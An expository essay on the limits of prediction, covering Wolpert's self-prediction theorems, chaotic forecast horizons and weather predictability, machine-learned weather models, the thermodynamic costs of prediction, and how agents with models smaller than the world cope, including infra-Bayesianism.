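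Wolpert shows that the same contradiction arises when a device is asked about events long after its answer, rather than about the answer itself. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same later state, as in classical mechanics. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the device is saying yes at 11 a.m. Before 11, the device is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it is saying yes at 11, the universe will be inside H at noon, and if it is saying no, the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong. Karl Popper had already argued in 1950 that, even in classical physics, a calculating machine can't predict all of its own future states.

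Adding more demons doesn't remove the limit, even though a second demon might be able to answer the question that the first can't. As Wolpert points out, a team of demons and an overseer who passes each question to the right member together form another inference device, so there is a question they can't answer either.

### Why chaos, quantum mechanics and computing power don't matter

The proof uses only the facts that the device's answer is part of the history of the universe and that people can ask questions about that history. It does not depend on what the laws of physics are.

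In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly, so imprecise measurements lead to wrong forecasts. A device with perfect measurements would still be wrong about H. Quantum mechanics may make some events random, but the theorem also holds in a universe without chance, and even in a universe with finitely many states.

More computing power doesn't help either. Computational irreducibility can delay an answer, but here the device has only two possible answers and both are wrong. Even if a programmer stored the correct answer in the device's memory in advance, the device would still answer incorrectly, because the stored answer is correct only if the device gives the opposite one.

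### Two devices predicting each other

The first theorem depends on a question designed so that one device must answer it wrongly. Wolpert's second theorem is about two devices predicting each other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will say yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if their answers differ, so one of them must be wrong.

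This clash can happen only if asking Bob his question doesn't prevent anyone from asking Alice hers. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. To infer Alice's answer, Bob needs one setup that always makes his answer match hers and another that always makes it differ. Alice needs the same two kinds of setup to infer his. If the devices are distinguishable, some history combines Bob's matching setup with Alice's differing one, and their answers would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. This proves the second demon theorem, that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

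Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid in which nothing moves or computes. Each square is a possible history and holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with its spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row and its answer is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its answer is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two spins match in every square of one row and differ in every square of another. Every column crosses both of those rows, so no column can match throughout or differ throughout, and the yellow device can't infer the purple one.

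The theorem allows prediction in one direction. In a group of devices whose setups can occur in any combination, at most one can infer all the others. Three devices can also each infer the next in a circle, provided that some combination of all three setups is impossible. In a 2000 paper, Wolpert counts people as computers and concludes that human intelligence must sometimes be wrong.

### Being right most of the time

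Both theorems are about guarantees, but for most predictors it would be enough to be right nearly always. Wolpert therefore gives each history a probability and scores a device by what he calls covariance accuracy. An answer counts +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For each question about the target, he takes the setup with the highest expected score, then averages those scores over the questions. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin scores 0.

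When the target is another device's yes-or-no answer, a score of ε means being right a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of the time, averaged over the two questions, so a score of one half means being right 75% of the time. A device asked about its own answer scores exactly 0, because it is always right about "is your answer yes?" and always wrong about "is your answer no?".

Now suppose two devices have two setups each, and that each setup is equally likely and statistically independent of the other device's. Let c with subscripts i and j be the average agreement between their answers when the first device has setup i and the second has setup j. It is +1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree. The first device uses whichever of its setups gives more agreement to answer "is the other's answer yes?", and its other setup to answer "is the other's answer no?". The same goes for the second device,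 so their scores are

$$\varepsilon_1=\tfrac14\,\lvert c_{11}+c_{12}-c_{21}-c_{22}\rvert,\qquad \varepsilon_2=\tfrac14\,\lvert c_{11}+c_{21}-c_{12}-c_{22}\rvert$$

Multiplying them gives

$$\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2=\tfrac1{16}\,\bigl\lvert (c_{11}-c_{22})^2-(c_{12}-c_{21})^2\bigr\rvert\le\tfrac14$$

because neither difference can be larger than 2, so neither square can be larger than 4. Wolpert points out that this resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product, though his framework has no measure of distance or time.

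The product reaches 1/4 when both devices score one half. Each device can then answer one of the two questions about the other perfectly and do no better than a coin toss on the remaining one. The formulas also imply that the two scores never add up to more than 1, so if one device predicts the other perfectly, the second can only guess.

The limit almost disappears if the setups are correlated. Suppose both devices have setup 1 and give the same answer 94% of the time. The other three combinations of setups each occur 2% of the time, and the devices then give opposite answers. Both devices score about 0.98, and both scores approach 1 as the 94% rises towards 100%. The devices are still distinguishable, so neither can be right in every history, but the conflicting questions rarely come up together. Wolpert says the second theorem becomes "barely true" once probabilities are included.

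Embedded agents in the same surroundings seldom have independent setups. Two drivers approaching the same junction, for example, see much the same road and probably ask themselves much the same questions. The 1/4 bound may therefore apply to fewer real predictors than it seems to.

### How much do the theorems rule out?

Both theorems guarantee some failure, but they don't establish how common failure is. They are consistent with a forecaster who is right about everything except H and a few questions like it. The failure may also concern something nobody would ever ask about. H, for example, is a vast collection of states of the entire universe, defined by one device's output an hour earlier.

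Wolpert accepts that his limits are often irrelevant in practice, since people usually want to predict a particular set of things, not everything. He also proves that if there are countably many possible histories, every quantity with at least three possible values has some device that can weakly infer it. But no single device can infer every quantity. This is rather weak guidance for someone deciding how to use limited computing power, because it doesn't identify which forecasts to give up.

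*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) is more dismissive of self-reference as an obstacle to prediction, arguing that no such paradox can stop Alice from predicting a different person, Bob. If Bob would defy any forecast he heard, Alice could seal hers in an envelope until he had acted. The essay therefore considers only whether Alice could physically gather enough information about Bob. Its argument is consistent with Wolpert's second theorem, which lets Alice infer Bob as long as Bob can't also infer Alice. The envelope wouldn't help her with H, though, because H depends on her answer whether or not anyone reads it.

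Physical limits on gathering information may be more important than paradoxes. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) uses the term "epistemic horizon" for any case in which an agent can't get a complete account of something physical. It lists four possible sources: chaos, logical paradox, events that nothing determines in advance, and the dynamical laws themselves. If a world's laws kept two kinds of matter from ever interacting, for example, an observer made of one kind could learn nothing about the other.

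The paper also describes a less extreme toy theory, in which observers are physical systems and learn about an object only by interacting with it. The theory is deterministic, yet an observer can't know the outcomes of certain measurements simultaneously. *The View from Within* (2026) asks whether this limit remains if an observer's entire physical state serves as its record. The answer depends on which of several kinds of epistemic horizon is meant. Such limits seem less contrived than H because they concern what an observer can learn about an ordinary object. However, they depend on the laws of an invented world, whereas Wolpert's theorems hold under any laws.

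### Predictable for whom?

Whether something is predictable can also depend on the instruments an agent has. Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2015) define predictability this way in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*. They consider an experiment whose result is 0 or 1. An extractor is an instrument that reads a finite number of bits from the world without disturbing it. A predictor is a program that takes those bits and outputs 0, 1 or "prediction withheld". The experiment is predictable for an agent if some predictor, using one of the agent's extractors, is never wrong and can make any number of correct predictions when the experiment is repeated enough times.

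One example starts with an endless string of 0s and 1s. The experiment deletes the first digit k times and reports the digit that is now in front. This is a standard case of chaos, since a difference far along the string eventually reaches the front. An agent who can read the first k + 1 digits of the original string can always predict the result, but it is unpredictable for an agent who can read only the first k. A more familiar example is a double pendulum, whose position an agent might be able to predict after it has swung for a short time but not after a long time. An experiment would be unpredictable in the strongest sense if no way of getting information about the system could make the result predictable. Physicists often mean this when they call quantum measurements unpredictable.

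An agent that can withhold a prediction can gain accuracy by giving up scope. Wolpert's devices can't do this, because they must answer yes or no. If a device could stay silent, it would avoid giving a wrong answer about H, but it still couldn't give the right one. If it stayed silent at eleven, the universe would be outside H at noon, and the right answer would have been yes. Abbott and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring the predictor to work without interacting with the system it predicts. An embedded agent can often meet that requirement when it predicts an eclipse, but not when it predicts people who will hear its forecast.

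### Can an agent know how far ahead it can predict?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) claims that an agent can't, in general, know when to stop trusting its forecasts. The paper considers an agent made up of a reasoning system, a predictor and an internal model. The agent's horizon is the longest time for which its predictor stays within a chosen error δ from every possible starting state. According to Ganguly, the reasoning system can't compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic deterministic environments.

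A proof sketch with two main parts supports this claim. The first part relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program. The sketch relates computing the horizon to this problem, but it doesn't show how an algorithm for computing horizons could be used to solve it. The second part relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The theorem doesn't imply that such a system is unable to prove how long a particular forecast will stay accurate.

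Ganguly's own formula also seems to count against the claim in the chaotic case. If an initial error ε grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ is the rate of growth, it passes the tolerance δ no later than

$$T(\varepsilon)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

With C equal to 1, an error that doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the tolerance will exceed it in about ten days. An agent that knows these constants can therefore compute a time by which its forecast will have failed. This spares it the search through an unlimited future that makes the halting problem unsolvable.

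A simpler argument without chaos does prove a similar claim. For any program p, we can build an environment that runs p one step per tick, showing 0 until p stops and 1 from then on. A predictor that always predicts 0 is right until p stops, or forever if p never stops. An algorithm that could compute this predictor's horizon in every such environment would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. But an agent may still be able to compute its horizon in the particular environment it lives in.

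An agent can also estimate its horizon from experience, by checking how far ahead its past forecasts stayed accurate. This needs no proof about the environment, but it assumes the future will resemble the past. In the environment that runs p, a predictor could be right for a million ticks and have no warning before p stops.

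## What does a finer or longer forecast cost?

A forecaster who can't learn anything more about tomorrow can make her forecast more accurate only by making it less precise. Suppose her best guess for tomorrow's temperature is 15 degrees, and her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A forecast of 14 to 16 degrees has a 38% chance of being right. Widening the range to 13 to 17 raises the chance to 68%, and 11 to 19 raises it to 95%.

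She can give a probability for every temperature instead of choosing a single range, but these probabilities may still be too confident or too vague. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes. In the simplest case, events that the forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability, regardless of the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

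Suppose July temperatures in a city average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4. Someone who forecasts that same distribution every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast never helps anyone decide whether to take a coat. The forecaster with 2-degree errors can also be calibrated, and her distribution is half as wide, so each of her forecasts carries one bit of information about the day's temperature. Claiming 1-degree errors would add 1.16 bits to her average log loss, while claiming 4-degree errors would add only 0.46 bits, so overstating her precision by a factor of two increases her loss more than understating it by the same factor.

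To become more precise without losing accuracy, a forecaster needs more information. If her errors come from independent noise in her measurements, averaging n measurements divides the error by √n. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as many measurements.

### The horizon of a chaotic system

Forecasting further ahead in a chaotic system also requires a much better measurement of its starting state. By the formula in Ganguly's paper, an initial error d grows to the forecaster's tolerance Δ in a time of about (1/λ) ln(Δ/d), where λ is the error's growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.35 per day, errors double about every two days, and an initial error of 1% of the tolerance gives a horizon of about 13 days. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds 6.6 days, so doubling the horizon to 26 days requires a hundredfold reduction.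 If the forecaster achieves this by averaging independent measurements, she needs ten thousand times as many.

Precision and horizon also trade off directly, because the formula depends only on the ratio of tolerance to initial error. With the same data, a forecast ten times finer has a horizon 6.6 days shorter.

### When better data stops helping

The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon, because a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might have a limit anyway. In his model, forecasts fail after about an hour for features the size of a cumulus cloud, after a few days for ordinary weather systems, and after a few weeks for the largest patterns. Errors also spread from small features to larger ones. Better observations confine the initial errors to smaller features, but errors grow faster there,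 so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

A lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), gives a short version of the argument. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller features, and let E(k) be the wind's kinetic energy at that scale. The time that an error takes to spread to features twice as large is then roughly

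$$\tau(k)=k^{-3/2}E(k)^{-1/2}$$

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), then τ is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, a typical value in turbulence, each halving of size multiplies τ by about 0.63. An error therefore takes a total of τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …), or about 2.7τ₀, to spread from the smallest features to the largest, where τ₀ is the time the last step takes. If τ₀ is five days, no forecast of the largest features can last beyond about 13.5 days. The first halving of the smallest observed size adds 3.1 days to the forecast, the second adds 2.0 and the third adds 1.25. If p is 3 or more, the steps don't get shorter at small scales, and better observations can extend the forecast without limit.

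According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy spectrum. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that later turbulence models confirmed Lorenz's theory, but that it remains unclear how those models relate to the real atmosphere.

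Zhang and colleagues describe the growth of errors with an equation that allows for both cases:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=(a\varepsilon+b)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, reached when the forecast is no better than a random day's weather. The constant a is the rate of exponential growth, and b is the growth that happens even when the initial error is zero. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in their *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, explain that if b is zero, better data can improve forecasts without limit. If b is positive, even perfect data gives a finite horizon. While the error is well below its maximum, the horizon for a tolerance δ and initial error ε₀ is

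$$T=\frac1a\ln\frac{\delta+b/a}{\varepsilon_0+b/a}$$

The table compares the two cases for a = 0.35 per day. In the last column, b/a is 1% of the tolerance, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Initial error, as a share of the tolerance | Horizon if b = 0 | Horizon if b > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 days | 6.3 days |
| 1% | 13.2 days | 11.2 days |
| 0.1% | 19.7 days | 12.9 days |
| 0 | no limit | 13.2 days |

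With a 10% initial error, the two cases are almost indistinguishable, and a tenfold improvement in the data extends the forecast by about five days or more in both. The limit matters only after that improvement.

### What weather forecasters pay

Physics-based weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly compute each cell's next state from its surroundings. Halving the grid's horizontal spacing quadruples the number of cells. The time step usually has to halve too, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross too many cells in one step. The amount of computation therefore increases about eightfold, or sixteenfold if the modellers also double the number of vertical levels.

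The ECMWF model that Zhang and colleagues used has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 levels, for a total of over 900 million grid points. It advances 450 seconds per step, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps and about 1.7 trillion grid-point updates. Reducing the spacing to 3 km would multiply the number of updates by about 27. Zhang and colleagues also used an American model with a 3 km grid, but had enough computing power for only one pair of runs, even with only 63 levels.

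Meteorologists often measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from the seasonal average with the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the usual threshold for a useful one is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that ECMWF's forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up stayed above this threshold for about ten days, compared with seven days thirty years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade. Better observations contributed to this gain, as did finer grids and faster computers.

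To test how much further forecasts could reach, Zhang and colleagues ran the 9 km model from two sets of ten slightly different starting states for each of six dates. In one set the differences matched the real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and in the other they were a tenth as large. The smaller differences extended the useful forecast of mid-latitude weather by up to five days, to about 15 days. Even then, runs that started almost identically had diverged completely by day 15. One run from Christmas Eve 2015 predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe, which actually had a cold surge, and extreme cold over most of the contiguous United States, where temperatures were mostly near normal.

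These experiments compare a model with itself, so they assume the model is perfect. Žagar and Szunyogh objected to how Zhang and colleagues treated model error. In their reply, Sun and colleagues argue that the objection doesn't apply to an estimate of the atmosphere's own limit, but they accept that better starting data alone wouldn't give forecasters the extra five days. They also accept that the estimate might change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and can represent storm clouds fully.

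Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) got a similar estimate from a different model in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*. They reduced the initial uncertainty in 12 real cases in steps, from its current size to a thousandth of that. They found that perfect starting data would add four or five days to the forecast, and that a 90% reduction in uncertainty would achieve nearly all of that gain. With current data, errors at large scales matter more than rapid error growth in clouds, which became the main obstacle only after the 90% reduction. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reach a similar conclusion about regional forecasts of winter storms. Lorenz's limit therefore seems to be real, but today's forecasts are still far enough from it that better measurements are worth buying.

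### Learned weather models

A machine-learned weather model uses a neural network trained on past weather to turn the current state of the atmosphere into a later one, instead of solving equations for the air's motion. It then feeds its output back in to forecast further ahead. Examples are Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill while using orders of magnitude less computation.

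They are so cheap partly because they track less detail and take longer steps.

| | ECMWF's physics-based model | GraphCast, small version | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | about 9 km | 1°, or 111 km at the equator | 0.25°, or 28 km at the equator |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 13 | 13 |
| Time step | 7.5 minutes | 6 hours | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours |

The small version of GraphCast forecasts six variables at each atmospheric level, including wind, temperature and humidity, and five at the surface, including rainfall. A forecast of the whole globe at one moment contains about 5.4 million numbers. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran the model through about 6,850 days of simulated weather in about four hours on a single graphics processor. That time included tracing errors back to the starting state. At that rate, a ten-day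 forecast takes about 21 seconds.

Users give up some scope for this speed. The small GraphCast can't represent thunderstorms, and Pangu-Weather doesn't take vertical wind or rainfall as inputs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned models also fail to forecast unprecedented extremes or reproduce the statistics of small-scale weather. Many become unreliable beyond the usual two-week range. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, drifted from a realistic climate or stopped reproducing the seasons.

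Leaving out detail may also make learned models more accurate. Pangu-Weather has four networks, each with a different time step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up, which may account for some of the difference. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to coarse-graining. A network trained on daily snapshots learns the average effect of small, fast motions on the large-scale weather without representing the motions themselves, whose errors grow rapidly.

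One test of this explanation used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables alone predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on complete data. The snapshot-trained networks also had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller. By the formula for chaotic systems, that would make the horizon about eight times longer for the same initial error and tolerance. But the networks trained on complete data reproduced the true system's error growth much better. An agent that only wants to forecast the slow variables should therefore prefer a network trained on the snapshots, but it shouldn't use that network to estimate how predictable the system is.

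### Forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to question the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to make the resulting forecast match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to match 32 days of weather, and these forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

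Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing what happened next. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that such starting states exist, and suggest that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least that long.

This inference is doubtful because small changes to a chaotic model's starting state have large effects later. Someone who knows the outcome can use those effects to steer the model towards it, even if the adjusted start is no closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim reply that matching a long sequence of weather states requires a very precise start, and that their average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the tropical circulation in a way that other evidence supports. But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared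 with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment seems to compensate for GraphCast's faults.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens the objection. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, tuned separately for each forecast, again reduced the ten-day error by 86%. So we can't tell from a good fit whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

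They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's average error over ten days by 31%, instead of 79%, but the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections, although the models may share some faults. In another experiment, a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast fitted the weather even better. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes their earlier interpretation uncertain, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. For now, the 27.5-day figure is weak evidence against a limit of about two weeks.

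### Paying before the question arrives

A learned model's fast forecasts depend on slow work done earlier. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by running a physics-based model with a grid of about 31 km and continually correcting it with observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such networks typically train on about 40 years of this kind of record. Before such a network can forecast anything, people have to make the observations, run the physics-based model over decades of weather and train the network.

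If training costs C_train and each forecast then costs C_run, the average cost over N forecasts is

$$\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{N}+C_{\text{run}}$$

Suppose training a learned model takes as much computation as 10,000 physics-based forecasts, and each learned forecast takes a thousandth as much as a physics-based one. After about 10,010 forecasts, the learned model will have used less computation in total. Someone who needs only one forecast would do better to run the physics-based model, unless they need the answer sooner than it can produce one. Training can take months without delaying any forecast, as long as it ends before anyone asks for one.

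*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) takes this exchange further. It uses an existing learned model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trains another network on it to forecast weeks or months ahead in a single step instead of hundreds. Once adapted to real conditions, the network had skill comparable to that of ECMWF's long-range system, and training on more artificial weather improved it further. But the network can only answer the kinds of question it was trained for, while a simulation can also be used for questions that nobody anticipated.

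### The price in heat

Every predictor also has to pay for its forecasts in energy. Still and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, derived a minimum cost for remembering things that don't help with prediction. They considered a physical system, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal and so carries information about it. Let I_mem be the mutual information between the system's state and the signal now, and I_pred the mutual information between the system's present state and the signal at the next step. The average energy that the system wastes, W, satisfies

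$$W\ge k_BT\ln 2\,\,(I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}})$$

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and information is in bits. At room temperature, k_BT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose a signal is either high or low, each half the time, and has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. A molecule that copies it perfectly holds 1 bit about the present signal but only 0.53 bits about the next one. Holding the other 0.47 bits uses at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step. This minimum would be zero if the signal never changed, and the whole bit would be useless for prediction if the signal changed at random.

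*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) notes that the derivation of this result assumes a constant temperature and a system that loses free energy as it settles after each change in the signal. A system can also waste more energy than the minimum. In simple models, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* that the waste equals the minimum when the signal changes very slowly. When the signal changes faster, the useless information can account for only part of the waste.

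Living cells also trade energy for speed and accuracy. In 2012 Ganhui Lan and colleagues studied how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts its sensors to a new background level of a chemical so that they can detect further changes. The bacterium needs this adaptation to judge whether conditions are improving as it swims, though the adaptation is not itself a forecast. In their model, the power required rises in proportion to the speed of adaptation but only with the logarithm of its accuracy. Doubling the speed doubles the power, while each tenfold reduction in error adds the same amount of power. When they starved real bacteria, the cells adapted more slowly but just as accurately.

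Physics also limits the speed of any computer. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses this result to calculate that a computer using all the energy in a kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies similar limits to the whole universe and estimates that it can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began.

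Real predictors are far from these limits. The graphics processor that Vonich and Hakim used, an NVIDIA A100, performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ low-precision arithmetic operations per second, roughly 10³⁶ times fewer than Lloyd's kilogram. It uses up to about 400 watts, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is over 400 million times k_BT ln 2, which is also the least heat that erasing one bit can produce. Even if each arithmetic operation involves a thousand logical steps, each step uses hundreds of thousands of times that minimum.

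Lloyd's computer could run a weather model with its grid spacing halved thirty times, from 9 km to less than a hundredth of a millimetre. If Lorenz was right, its forecasts of day-to-day weather would still fail after about two weeks.

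## How can a model smaller than the world cover what matters?

An agent's world-model is whatever it stores and computes to predict its environment. The agent saves memory and time by leaving things out of the model, but it has to decide what to leave out before it knows what will matter.

Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) using two proverbs. To follow "look before you leap" completely, people would have to consider every way the world might be and choose a single plan for the rest of their lives. Savage thought this was ridiculous, because nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People mostly follow the other proverb, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and deal with one limited problem at a time.

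Savage called the description of such a limited problem a small world. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg and three actions, there are only six outcomes to compare. But this small world leaves out whether the stove works. If the stove is broken, the cook should leave the egg in its shell, which isn't one of the three actions. Savage said he couldn't give a rule for choosing small worlds, and thought the choice might always take judgement and experience.

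In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined three robots that choose badly which consequences to consider. Each has to fetch its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to explode. R1 pulls out the wagon holding the battery, without working out that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. Its designers build R1D1 to deduce the consequences of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers teach their last robot, R2D1, to ignore irrelevant consequences. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still identifying thousands of consequences to ignore.

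Dennett was illustrating the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. They found that describing an action in logic meant stating everything it leaves unchanged as well as everything it changes. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take almost 100,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that nothing else changes. Dennett's version is harder, because an agent that checks every fact for relevance has already used the time it wanted to save. A small model avoids this checking by leaving out most of the facts.

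### When no hypothesis is true

If all of an agent's hypotheses leave things out, none of them is exactly true, so realizability fails. The agent then loses a guarantee that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962: if an agent gives the truth any prior probability above zero, its forecasts eventually match the true probabilities of what it goes on to observe. The bound on a Bayesian agent's total log loss still holds, but it only compares the agent with its best hypothesis, which may predict badly.

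Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example. An agent assumes that it is watching tosses of a coin, and that every bias is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after h heads in n tosses it should give the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If the tosses do come from a coin, this forecast converges to the coin's true bias. If heads and tails simply alternate, it settles at one half, the best fixed bias for that sequence. But suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run is all the other side, so the forecast never settles.

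After ten runs, or 1,023 tosses, exactly a third of the tosses are heads. The best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight, has a total log loss of 939 bits. The bound limits the agent's loss to at most ten bits more, but someone who had noticed the pattern would have had almost no loss.

A wrong assumption about one part of the world can also spoil forecasts of another part. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described an agent that has the right theory of the even-numbered bits in a sequence but not of the odd-numbered ones. For example, each even bit might have a 70% chance of being 1, while every odd bit is 0. The agent's first hypothesis is right about the even bits but gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. Under its second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Each odd bit cuts the first hypothesis's odds against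 the second by a factor of five, while each even bit raises them by only about 9% on average. The agent soon becomes almost certain of the coin-toss hypothesis, so it gives each even bit about a 50% chance of being 1 instead of 70%.

Actions are harder to guarantee than forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI's actions are good all assume realizability.

A reader of Gelb's article questioned whether an agent needs to be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose a function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are, and the learner doesn't know which. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which one the function returns by submitting a single network in which every point is connected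 to every other. Someone replied under the article that such cases are contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could write down a learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

### Using a set of probabilities instead of one

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is one response. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) suggests that an agent that can't learn its whole environment might still learn a property of it, such as that every other bit is 0. In this theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis that every other bit is 0 is the set of all distributions with that property, whatever probabilities they give the remaining bits.

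The agent values each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and takes the action for which this is highest:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

Here M(a) is the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows if the agent takes action a, and r is the reward. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least this value. Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set wouldn't work as well, because it would produce a single distribution and bring back the Bayesian agent's problems.

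*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. These probabilities can change in any way every round, so past results don't help predict future ones. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 30% and 40%, and always chooses the second machine. A Bayesian agent has to assume some distribution within the ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treats all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would choose the same machine.

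A Bayesian can lose money when the unmodelled part of the world is a better predictor than he is. In Gelb's example, a predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian who thinks yes and no are equally likely for both. Bob can bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if wrong, so each bet seems to be worth five cents. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might pick the question. She refuses to bet because every bet has a negative value in the worst case, while refusing is worth zero.

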